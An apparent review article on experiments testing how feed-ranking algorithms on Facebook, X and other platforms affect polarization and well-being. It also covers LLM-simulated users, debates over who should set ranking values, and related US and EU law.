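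The choice of comparison feeds also makes the results harder to interpret. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed is a poor test of alternatives to engagement ranking, because people joined groups and followed pages expecting Facebook to filter the posts. Without that filter, hyperactive accounts can dominate the feed. Meta also made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological experiment, so the control group didn't have the usual feed. If those changes made the control group's feed calmer, the experiment would have understated the effect of the ordinary ranking.

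### Switching X's ranking on and off

All three Meta feed experiments took something away from people who were used to Facebook's ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching a ranked feed on and switching it off. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's ranked For You feed or its chronological Following feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of participants had been using For You before the study and the rest had been using Following, so the team could measure the two effects separately.

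Switching to the ranked feed moved some opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to switch thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those assigned to stay. People assigned to switch also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and were less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all these opinions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

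Stopping had no detectable effect. The index rose by 0.02, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, whereas it would have fallen by about 0.12 if stopping had reversed the effect of starting.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed more posts from conservatives and political activists and fewer from news organisations, which supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one. People who started using the ranking became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who later turns the ranking off still follows those accounts and so still sees their posts.

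This is plausible, but only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. They had also chosen it over X's default, so they may react differently from other users. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge they couldn't adjust for personality.

They suggest that the same mechanism helps explain why the Meta experiments found no political effects. That explanation fits the results for opinions on issues, since most Facebook users had years to follow accounts that its ranking showed them. It doesn't explain why affective polarization stayed the same, because even turning on the ranking on X didn't change affective polarization. The estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations on an index that combines affective polarization with partisanship.

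### Does it matter what a ranking targets?

Chronological order sorts posts by time, and Nyhan and colleagues' method sorted them by source. Both leave many hostile posts where they were. Piccardi and colleagues' extension targeted hostile posts specifically and changed how people felt about the other party. But the estimates are closer together than the headlines suggest, so they don't firmly establish that content is the right target.

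In the table, negative numbers mean less polarization. The ranges for X's ranking come from the published p-values, and the figures for the ten-day experiment rely on an assumed standard deviation of 20 degrees for the ratings.

| Change to the feed | Effect in standard deviations | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | Within 0.03 of zero | About −0.1 to 0.1 |
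| X's ranking switched on | −0.004 | About −0.04 to 0.03 |
| X's ranking switched off | 0.002 | About −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Five rankers in the six-month trial | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Fewer hostile posts on X for ten days | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.01 |

Most of the rankers in the six-month trial also targeted content, and their average effect is so small that it falls within the ranges above it in the table, or right at the edge. Only the ten-day estimate differs noticeably from the others, and it is imprecise. Nyhan and colleagues do provide some evidence of a real difference, because they say their experiment could detect an effect of 0.019 standard deviations in its sample, which is smaller than the six-month result. Their range in the table is wider because they calculated it after weighting the answers to represent Facebook users in general.

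The amount of hostility removed could explain the pattern just as well as the target does. People in Nyhan and colleagues' control group saw 267 posts a day, about eight of them uncivil. Showing fewer like-minded sources removed only about one of those eight. The chronological feed, which nearly halved the uncivil share, would have removed about four from the same baseline. Piccardi and colleagues' extension removed about 15 hostile posts a day, from people they had chosen because their feeds contained politics. The two teams defined hostility differently, so the comparison is rough. This explanation also doesn't fit all the evidence, since adding about four hostile posts a day on X seemed to have as large an effect as removing 15.

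Survey timing may also matter. The day after the ten-day experiment ended, participants rated the other party while the posts were fresh in their minds. The Meta teams surveyed people over several weeks after the election, by which time participants may have got used to their new feeds.

No experiment on live feeds has shown that targeting content works better than chronological order. On Jia and colleagues' mock social network, the two did about equally well.

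### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that people felt worse with less hostility in their feeds. For six weeks, their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if Perspective predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a conversation. This cut toxic content from 7.75% of what people saw to almost nothing. The extension hid nothing from one control group and hid a similar amount of content at random from the other, to test whether losing posts of any kind would upset people.

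Participants filled in two standard questionnaires that screen for anxiety and depression. People with the filter had more symptoms than the control groups, by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). This is 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and one point on a 27-point depression scale. Random hiding had no such effect. The results were similar during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025.

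The filter also raised the share of people above a standard cutoff for moderate anxiety or depression by 12 percentage points, from about 31%. If scores followed a bell curve, raising everyone's score by 0.15 standard deviations would push only five or six more people in 100 over the cutoff. The harm may have fallen mostly on people who were already close to the cutoff, or the 12-point increase may be partly due to chance.

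Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which the team sees as the main clue to what went wrong. A rude post from a friend is unpleasant, but you also learn from it what your friends are arguing about. The effect on symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from personal accounts rather than from public figures and organisations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organised by topic. It also seemed larger for Democrats and Republicans than for independents.

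On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favored the reader's party, 11% favored the other party, and the rest were unclear. A filter meant to protect people from abuse may therefore have made their political allies seem less active.

The loneliness result is less certain than the result for symptoms. The team added the loneliness questions partway through the study, so the estimate comes from 342 survey responses, or about 171 people answering twice. Including later answers from earlier participants lowers the estimate to 0.21, which is still statistically significant.

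The filter also barely changed people's beliefs about how common discrimination is or how generous strangers are. The researchers had thought a cleaner feed might make those beliefs more positive, which could have improved people's mental health. The same surveys covered political attitudes, but the team is reporting those results in a separate paper.

The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, because the others didn't complete the second survey or didn't use the platforms with the extension running. People dropped out at similar rates with and without the filter, which makes serious bias less likely. The size of the effect is also surprising. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite experiments in which people who left Facebook before an election felt slightly better, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. If all these results are right, toxic posts do their readers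 some good, while the rest of Facebook does them more harm. That could be true if, for instance, the main harm comes from comparing yourself with other people, but another experiment is needed to test it.

Reranking may avoid some of this drawback, since the six-month trial found no significant effect on well-being, but it can also push a friend's angry post too far down the feed to be seen. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions, or labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look. However, warnings raised free-speech concerns in Jia and colleagues' experiment.

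### Larger effects that fade

Researchers have tried many other ways to reduce hostility between the parties, such as arranging conversations between political opponents. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), a review by political scientists at Dartmouth College and the University of Pennsylvania, combines results for 77 treatments from 25 studies. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. The effects were smaller in the ten-day trial (2.1 degrees) and the six-month trial (1.5 degrees). Jia and colleagues found an effect close to the review's average, 5 degrees, which they measured within minutes.

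A small effect can add up to more than a large one if it lasts longer. Suppose a conversation lowers someone's hostility by 5.4 degrees, and the benefit shrinks steadily to nothing over 14 days. Averaged over a year, that is a reduction of about 0.1 degrees. A feed that kept hostility 1.5 degrees lower all year would have an average effect about 15 times as large. This assumes the feed's effect lasts as long as the ranking stays on, which nobody has tested for a full year.

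The review team also ran two large experiments that tested combining treatments in one sitting or repeating them. *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (Keskintürk, 2025) quotes their conclusion that such treatments are "not, on their own, a scalable solution" to conflict across society. Sean Westwood, the review's senior author, argues in Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) that attempts to change individuals face political and media systems that reward outrage with votes and viewers. Reranking could be different if a platform did it for everyone, because it would change what one of those systems rewards.

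### How writers respond to a ranking

Researchers have mostly studied whether a ranking changes the people who read the feed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that it also changes what people post. A ranking gives some posts more attention, people who post learn what spreads, and over time the supply of posts changes for everyone. An engagement ranking could therefore do serious damage even if three months with a different feed doesn't change anyone's opinions.

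Ordinary trials can't detect how reranking changes what people post. Suppose a platform has 10 million users and researchers rerank the feeds of 1,000 of them. A writer with 50,000 followers would have about five followers in the experiment. If those five stop seeing her angriest posts, she won't notice and will keep writing them. If the platform reranked everyone's feed, the same posts might lose most of their audience, and she would have a reason to write something else.

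The problem affects the Meta results too. One explanation Iyer reports for the chronological experiment's results is that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends posted and shared, and therefore what participants saw.

Clementson's commentary gives a reason to expect this effect but does not measure it. Gauthier and colleagues provide some indirect support. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to X's ranking followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. New followers are a visible reward, which might encourage activists to post more similar content.

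In response to a value-based ranking, some writers might drop the insults, while others would learn which insults the language model misses or add a compassionate sentence to an attack. So the effect on a whole platform could be larger or smaller than the trials suggest.

To find out, researchers could rerank the feeds of entire communities, so that most of a writer's audience gets the same treatment. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, argue that open networks such as Bluesky make it easier to run experiments without a company's permission, because outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation services. Even on Bluesky, a writer would notice a difference only if enough of their readers used the experimental feed.

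### Experiments on simulated users

Simulations are much cheaper than experiments with real users. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test ways to get people to engage with reliable news. Each simulated user was a copy of GPT-4o-mini with a name, age, gender and education level. In each of 20 rounds, the model read a feed of 40 real posts from X and chose which to like, comment on or repost, and which authors to follow. The main outcome was engagement with news, so the study provides no direct evidence about polarization.

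The simulated users were in five groups. One group saw an unaltered feed, and the other four saw two or four news posts added to each feed.

| Change to each feed | News reactions per round | Share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Two added, shown as posts by celebrities | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added and moved to first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

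To check the simulation against real people, Li and colleagues compared it with a field experiment on YouTube by Yu and colleagues, who got the site to recommend more news. They divided each study's effect by the amount of news added:

effect per dose = rise in news share of engagement / rise in news share of the feed

On YouTube, the share of news rose by 12 percentage points in people's recommendations and by 16.3 points in what they watched, a ratio of 1.36. The simulation's ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four. This is a close match, but it covers only one experiment, and watching a video differs from liking a post.

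The reranking result has no such check, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Real people scroll down a feed and stop when they get bored. The model receives all 40 posts as one long text, and language models tend to give more weight to some positions in a long text than to others. In the unaltered feeds, 70% of reactions went to the first three posts, and the top post got as much engagement whether or not it was news. The simulation may therefore mostly measure how a post's position in a list affects GPT-4o-mini's responses. With news at the top, the simulated users also produced about four reactions for every five promoted posts, which is implausible because few real people respond to that much of what they read.

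Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single model, gave the simulated users little personality, and didn't adapt the feeds to anyone's behaviour. They also note that language models tend to favour accurate information whatever persona they are given, which could inflate engagement with reliable news. They recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

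Even for that purpose, it matters which outcome is measured. In the simulation, adding news looks like a success because engagement with news goes up. But when Stray and colleagues added news to real feeds, people didn't score better on a news quiz, and they reported worse experiences on the platforms.

This simulation couldn't show how writers adapt to a new ranking, because its users never wrote posts and its feeds came from a fixed collection. A simulation that included writers could in principle show this adaptation, which ordinary trials miss, but that would depend on whether a language model changes its writing for the same reasons people do. Li and colleagues propose publishing a simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people, which is a good general test. Hiding toxic posts would have been a hard case, since many people would have expected it to improve users' mental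 health, and a model trained on what people write might well have predicted the same.

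## Arguments over who should choose the values

Experimental evidence that a ranking makes people a degree or two warmer toward their opponents can't establish that anyone had the right to choose that outcome for them. Critics of value-based ranking worry that it imposes its designers' values, makes posts expressing justified anger harder to find, and gives owners and governments a tool for promoting themselves. Letting users choose the values addresses some of these concerns, but it does little about the harm that one person's feed does to other people. The largest platforms have mostly avoided the question of who should choose. By late 2026, X and Meta both used language models in their feeds, but neither ranked mainly by stated values.

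### Changing people's feelings without telling them

A ranking that secretly shifts how people feel about a political party looks like manipulation, even if the shift is for the better. In the ten-day experiment on X, about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, yet their feelings changed. They had agreed to take part in a study, but if a platform made the same change for everyone, most users would never hear about it. Facebook faced this complaint in 2014, after its researchers and academic colleagues published an experiment that had changed how many emotional posts 689,003 people saw. The measured effects were tiny, but the experiment caused an outcry because nobody had asked those people for permission.

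The usual reply is that engagement ranking already promotes some values over others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues added up the ratings for each value in participants' ordinary X feeds, giving more weight to posts near the top. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.14, and those with a social focus 1.55. These averages don't show how much of the gap comes from the ranking, because people may post more about pleasure and novelty than about caring. Epstein and colleagues' audit is better evidence because it compared the posts X promoted with other posts from the same accounts.

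The weights in X's code also reflect judgements that someone at X made about what matters. In the version Mick describes, a predicted like adds 0.708 points and a predicted report subtracts 234. A 1% chance that the user will report a post lowers the post's score by 2.34 points, more than three times what a like would add if it were certain. Switching to a language model doesn't avoid such judgements. Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that the wording of a ranking prompt is itself a choice of values.

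The reply that every ranking favors something refutes the claim that engagement ranking is neutral. But it doesn't justify any particular replacement, because the same argument would work equally well for a feed that promoted obedience or loyalty to the governing party.

Many people also find deliberate influence more objectionable than influence that is a side effect. A ranker designed to reduce animosity is meant to change people's feelings, while one that predicts clicks may make them colder toward their opponents without being designed to. However, a company that knows about this side effect and keeps the ranking has also made a choice, so the lack of intent only partly excuses it.

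To defend a specific replacement, its designers need evidence that it does some good without unacceptable drawbacks, and a reason to think the people affected would agree to it. Of the rankers in the six-month trial, the one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones best fits the first requirement, although its benefit was very small. The second requirement probably favours reducing contempt between neighbours over promoting tradition or novelty, since people with very different politics can want less contempt.

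Another defense is to choose a fair procedure instead of a value. Stray and colleagues describe their rankers as attempts to build impartial mediators, and one ranker promoted posts that a model expected both Republicans and Democrats to like. That avoids taking one party's side, but it still favors positions the two parties share. If both main parties opposed votes for women, for example, posts campaigning for women's suffrage would rank low.

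Telling users what the ranking does and letting them turn it off would answer most of the objection that it manipulates them, but might also weaken the effect. None of the live trials told participants which way the ranking would shift their feeds, so nobody knows whether people would still feel warmer toward their opponents if they knew this was the aim. On Jia and colleagues' mock network, the only change participants could see was a warning over hostile posts, and it made them feel that the platform threatened free expression.

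### When an angry post is also important

People who have suffered an injustice are often angry, and their posts may sound much like partisan abuse. In an invented example, a woman writes:

"My brother died in the county jail. The coroner's report I've attached shows that guards ignored him for nine hours. The governor's party says jail deaths are down, which is a lie. Its voters are heartless, and I won't have any of them at the funeral. Nobody should work with that party on anything until it opens the files."

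Under the rules of the ten-day experiment on X, this post could easily score four, for dislike, refusal of contact, opposition to cooperation and skepticism toward an inconvenient fact. If it started in third place, it would drop to position 123, where most of her readers would miss it. If she left out the line about the funeral, the post would score three and stay in third place.

The score doesn't depend on whether she is right. Even if the jail figures were false, the model would still count her disbelief as a hostile feature. The server would also have ignored an image of the coroner's report. Stray and colleagues' stricter ranker has a similar problem, because it subtracts points for moral outrage whatever the cause.

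Stray and colleagues reply that their goal is to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. They call disagreement a basic feature of democracy and draw on conflict resolution practice and agonistic theory, which treats lasting conflict between political opponents as normal and healthy. On this view, the woman should be able to accuse the governor's party as forcefully as she likes, and the ranking should only discourage her from dismissing millions of the party's voters.

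That is a reasonable aim, but the trial's main measure can't show whether a ranking achieves it. People may rate the other party more warmly because they now argue with it more fairly, or because they no longer hear about deaths in its jails. Stray and colleagues also measured empathy and support for violence, which are closer to the aim, and found no significant change in either. A more direct test would check whether people with the new feed are as likely as the control group to learn about confirmed cases of wrongdoing.

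Defenders also point out that reranking moves posts without removing them. The woman's followers could still find her post on her profile, and someone with a calmer style could repost the report. This is an advantage over deletion, but a small one for a post at position 123. Reranking is also harder for her to challenge, because platforms usually tell people when they delete a post but may not when they move one down.

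A woman who has just lost her brother could rewrite her post without the insults, and it would probably keep its place in the feed. But this puts the work on her, and a public relations office will always find it easier to sound calm. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in content moderation, where people from minority groups quoted racist abuse to report it and platforms mistook their posts for hate speech. Treating anger from both political parties identically doesn't guarantee fairness either, because the party out of power may have more to complain about. If the model's labels also lean toward one side, the imbalance gets worse.

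Nobody has counted how many hostile posts contain something the reader needs to know. The average participant in the ten-day experiment would normally have seen about 17 hostile posts a day. If one in 20 contained something important, demoting 90% of hostile posts would hide five or six important ones a week. If only one in 1,000 did, it would hide about one every nine weeks, and many people would accept that for a calmer feed.

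Designers could reduce the loss by penalizing contempt for ordinary voters but not anger at officials, or by exempting posts that offer evidence. In the example, the ranker might subtract one point for the attached report, which would lower the score to three and keep the post where it was. But then the model would have to judge from a short text whether the evidence is genuine, and people who post abuse would learn to attach documents.

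### Who else could use the tool

A platform that can rank hostile posts lower can do the same to criticism of its owner. With a language model, this takes little more than changing a sentence in the instructions. A government official could define "support for undemocratic practices" to include protests against the government. Alexandria lets each user raise or lower posts that express the value "Obedient", but a state could raise them for everyone.

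Governments and platforms already influence which values feeds promote. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy". In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Musk's own posts by 1,000 after one of them got fewer views than a post by President Biden. In early 2024 Meta stopped recommending political posts on Threads, except in a list of trending topics, which the Columbia Journalism Review explained didn't use the recommendation algorithm. Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, and both changes applied to users who hadn't asked for them.

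None of these cases required a language model to score posts for values, so banning value-based ranking wouldn't prevent this kind of abuse. But language models make it easier to carry out and harder to detect. A keyword filter misses criticism that uses unexpected words, and users soon notice which words disappear. A language model can recognise the same criticism even when it is worded differently, and can rank those posts just low enough that their authors blame their writing for the small audience.

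Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that platforms or governments could use their method to force values on a population. They say their discussion section will cover this risk and ways to reduce it, but the section never addresses the risk directly.

Publishing the rules is one safeguard, and it suits value-based ranking because critics can read a definition such as "dislike for opposing partisans" and argue with it. An engagement model's values are harder to find. X (2026) says in the notes to its code that it has dropped all hand-written features and relies on a Grok-based model to learn what is relevant from each user's past behaviour. No line in that code specifies a preference for tradition over caring, even if the ranking favors tradition in practice.

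But a company can publish much of its system and still leave out important parts. In January 2026 Musk promised to release X's ranking code and to repeat the release every four weeks, PPC Land reports. That month's release didn't appear to include the weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. X published the weights in August.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) recommends that platforms disclose every value in the ranking formula and its weight, along with the measures they use to judge long-term benefit to users and the performance of their product teams. The measures of team performance may be the most revealing, because a company that promises a kinder feed but promotes managers for raising time spent gives those managers a reason to weaken the kindness score. For a feed run by a language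 model, platforms would also need to disclose the full instructions and the model version. Outsiders would have to record real feeds to check that the published rules are the ones in use.

### What user choice can and can't fix

If users choose the values, the platform imposes less on them, and an owner has less power to promote a cause. This was part of the reason for building Alexandria. Kolluri and colleagues observe that earlier projects ranked feeds by a single value that researchers or platforms picked without asking users. People's needs also differ, so no central rule can meet them all. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of false news, which some people never want to see, while others want to know what their relatives are reading so they can talk to them about it.

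Letting people choose the values doesn't seem to produce selfish feeds, at least in a short test. When participants set Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders, values about the welfare of others rose by 4.47 points in their feeds, compared with 1.27 for values about personal success. The maximum possible rise was 42.4. Values about openness to change rose by 3.83, and those about tradition and security by 1.31. However, the participants were paid volunteers in a single session, and people may choose more virtuously when they know researchers are watching.

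Most people may never use the controls. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, about three-quarters of participants were using X's default ranked feed when they enrolled, although they could have switched to the chronological one with a tap. Some of them surely preferred the ranked feed, but whoever sets the default still decides what most people see, so offering a choice doesn't settle what the default should be.

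People can also choose feeds that rarely challenge them. The audit of Twitter found that ranking by stated preferences removed many posts from the other side, and in Ghasemian and colleagues' tests, a prompt that asked only for personalization favored videos that matched the viewer's politics. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can change a value's share of the feed. For instance, if 95% of users see at least two posts about tradition in every 100, the system might never let anyone go below two. They also suggest promoting posts that express values the user has turned down but that a broad range of people appreciate. Either rule would keep some variety in the feed, but someone other than the user would have to set it, so part of the original objection would remain.

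The case for letting users choose is weakest when a feed harms people other than its reader. Suppose 10,000 people share a network, and each enjoys an angry feed more than a calm one by 1 unit. Each person who switches to the calm feed becomes a little kinder, which benefits every member, including themselves, by 0.001 units. If everyone switches, each person gains 10 units and loses 1, for a net gain of 9. But a person deciding alone would lose 1 unit and gain only 0.001, so they keep the angry feed. Pollution works the same way, which is why few governments leave it to individual choice.

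The example assumes that the benefits to others are large, but nobody has measured them. The feed trials changed too few people's feeds to show how a whole network would respond. If the benefits are small, there is little reason to override people's own choices.

Communities and outside developers could also choose the values, as well as users and platforms. On Mastodon, a social network made up of many independently run servers, communities can set their own rules. On Bluesky, outside developers can use tools such as Skyfeed and Graze to build feeds that anyone can subscribe to.

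| Who sets the values | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | It can rerank all available posts for everyone, so writers have a reason to adapt | One company decides for everyone |
| Each user | The person who reads the feed has agreed to it | Many people keep the default, and nobody can fix a shared problem alone |
| A community | Members can debate rules that suit their own discussions | Moderators can abuse their power, and members who disagree may have to leave |
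| An outside feed provider | Users can switch feeds without losing their contacts | It depends on the network for access, and may be no more open about its methods than a platform |

Outside providers offer the best protection against a self-serving platform owner, because people can leave a bad feed without leaving their friends. They do less about shared harms, since people who enjoy angry feeds can pick a provider that supplies them. A platform's default feed reaches those people but gives the owner more power. A sensible compromise would be a mild, public default that people can easily replace with an outside provider's feed. This would work only if the platform gave outside providers the same posts it uses for its own feed.

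### What platforms had adopted by late 2026

X uses a language-model design to predict behaviour. It continually trains its ranking on users' likes, reposts and replies, according to its help page *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*. On another help page, X promises content that is "relevant, credible, and safe", but its published ranking formula has no term for credibility.

The changes X announced in 2026 mostly concern relationships and behaviour. In July it gave more prominence to people who follow each other, because replies from strangers had made conversations feel like a "battleground", according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). In October, Musk described work on predicting how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To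 Focus on Read Time* (2026). Reading time may indicate interest better than a like does, but people also finish posts that infuriate them.

A few of X's rules do judge the quality of a post. By Mick's reading of the code, X keeps posts it labels as insulting people out of the For You feeds of anyone who doesn't follow the author. This rule makes a value judgement to filter out one kind of post, but it doesn't rank the remaining posts by how kind they are. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X also uses Grok to find accounts that post engagement bait and remove them from its payment program for creators. This could affect what people write more directly than a change in ranking, because it affects their income.

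Mick also found an inactive rule labelled "negativity", which would cut the score of some posts from strangers by 70%. It would apply to those with more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or with unusually many clicks on a link. Unlike value-based ranking, it wouldn't take the content of the posts into account. The woman's post about the jail might well qualify, since people would want to share it but might hesitate to "like" a post about a death.

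Meta also relies on predicted interest, according to its *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, but its newer controls let people correct the predictions. On Threads, people make requests to Dear Algo in public posts, which others can repost to apply the same requests to their own feeds. Meta launched the feature in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Instagram has a similar control for short videos, Your Algorithm, which it plans to extend to search and the main feed, according to Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me to control my feed's*.

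Meta's examples of Dear Algo requests are all about topics. Someone could presumably ask for less cruelty or more honesty, but Meta doesn't promise in its announcement that the system can judge either. Requests are also public. Asking for more basketball is harmless, but people may hesitate to ask for fewer furious political posts because the friends who write them can see the request.

### What the law allows and requires

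The main US ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, after complaints that the companies silenced conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan also wrote in the majority opinion that a platform engages in its own speech when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state can't override those choices just to get what it considers a better balance of views.

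A platform that chose to promote compassion or demote partisan contempt would have strong protection under the First Amendment, and a state that ordered it to do so would probably lose in court. This protection helps keep governments from dictating a feed's values, but it also covers an owner who chooses to promote their own politics. Informal pressure from officials is also hard to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about federal pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure had caused their injuries.

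The majority left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying the platform's own standards. A feed with stated values may therefore have a stronger claim to be speech than one that only predicts clicks. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the model to determine what counts as hateful. A detailed written definition, such as those for the eight hostile features in the X experiment, would make it easier to answer yes.

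Lower courts are still working out the consequences. In August 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so a law that shields websites from liability for users' posts didn't protect them. A platform that claims its ranking as speech may therefore be liable for harm the ranking causes. In September 2025 another appeals court declined to block most of a California law restricting personalized feeds for children, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works.

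The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates the process of ranking feeds more than the values behind it. DSA Observatory's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* explains that Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, and Article 25 bans deceptive or manipulative interface designs. If moving hostile posts down became one of a platform's main ranking criteria, keeping that secret would break the law. But the platform could disclose the change in its terms and conditions, which few people read, and the Act doesn't explicitly require it to publish numerical weights.

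The Act has extra requirements for very large platforms. They must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and they must assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to public debate and elections. One remedy the Act lists is changing the recommender system, which could push a company toward demoting hostile content even though no law names civility as a value. The European Commission enforces these duties, so it has some influence over what counts as a risk to public debate. People who worry about capture by governments have reason to watch how it uses that power.

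In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover the recommender system, including the switch to a Grok-based system. Courts can also enforce the rules. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling, after the apps had switched people back to the default feed when they reopened the apps. According to X's help page, its app reopens on whichever of the two feeds the person used last.
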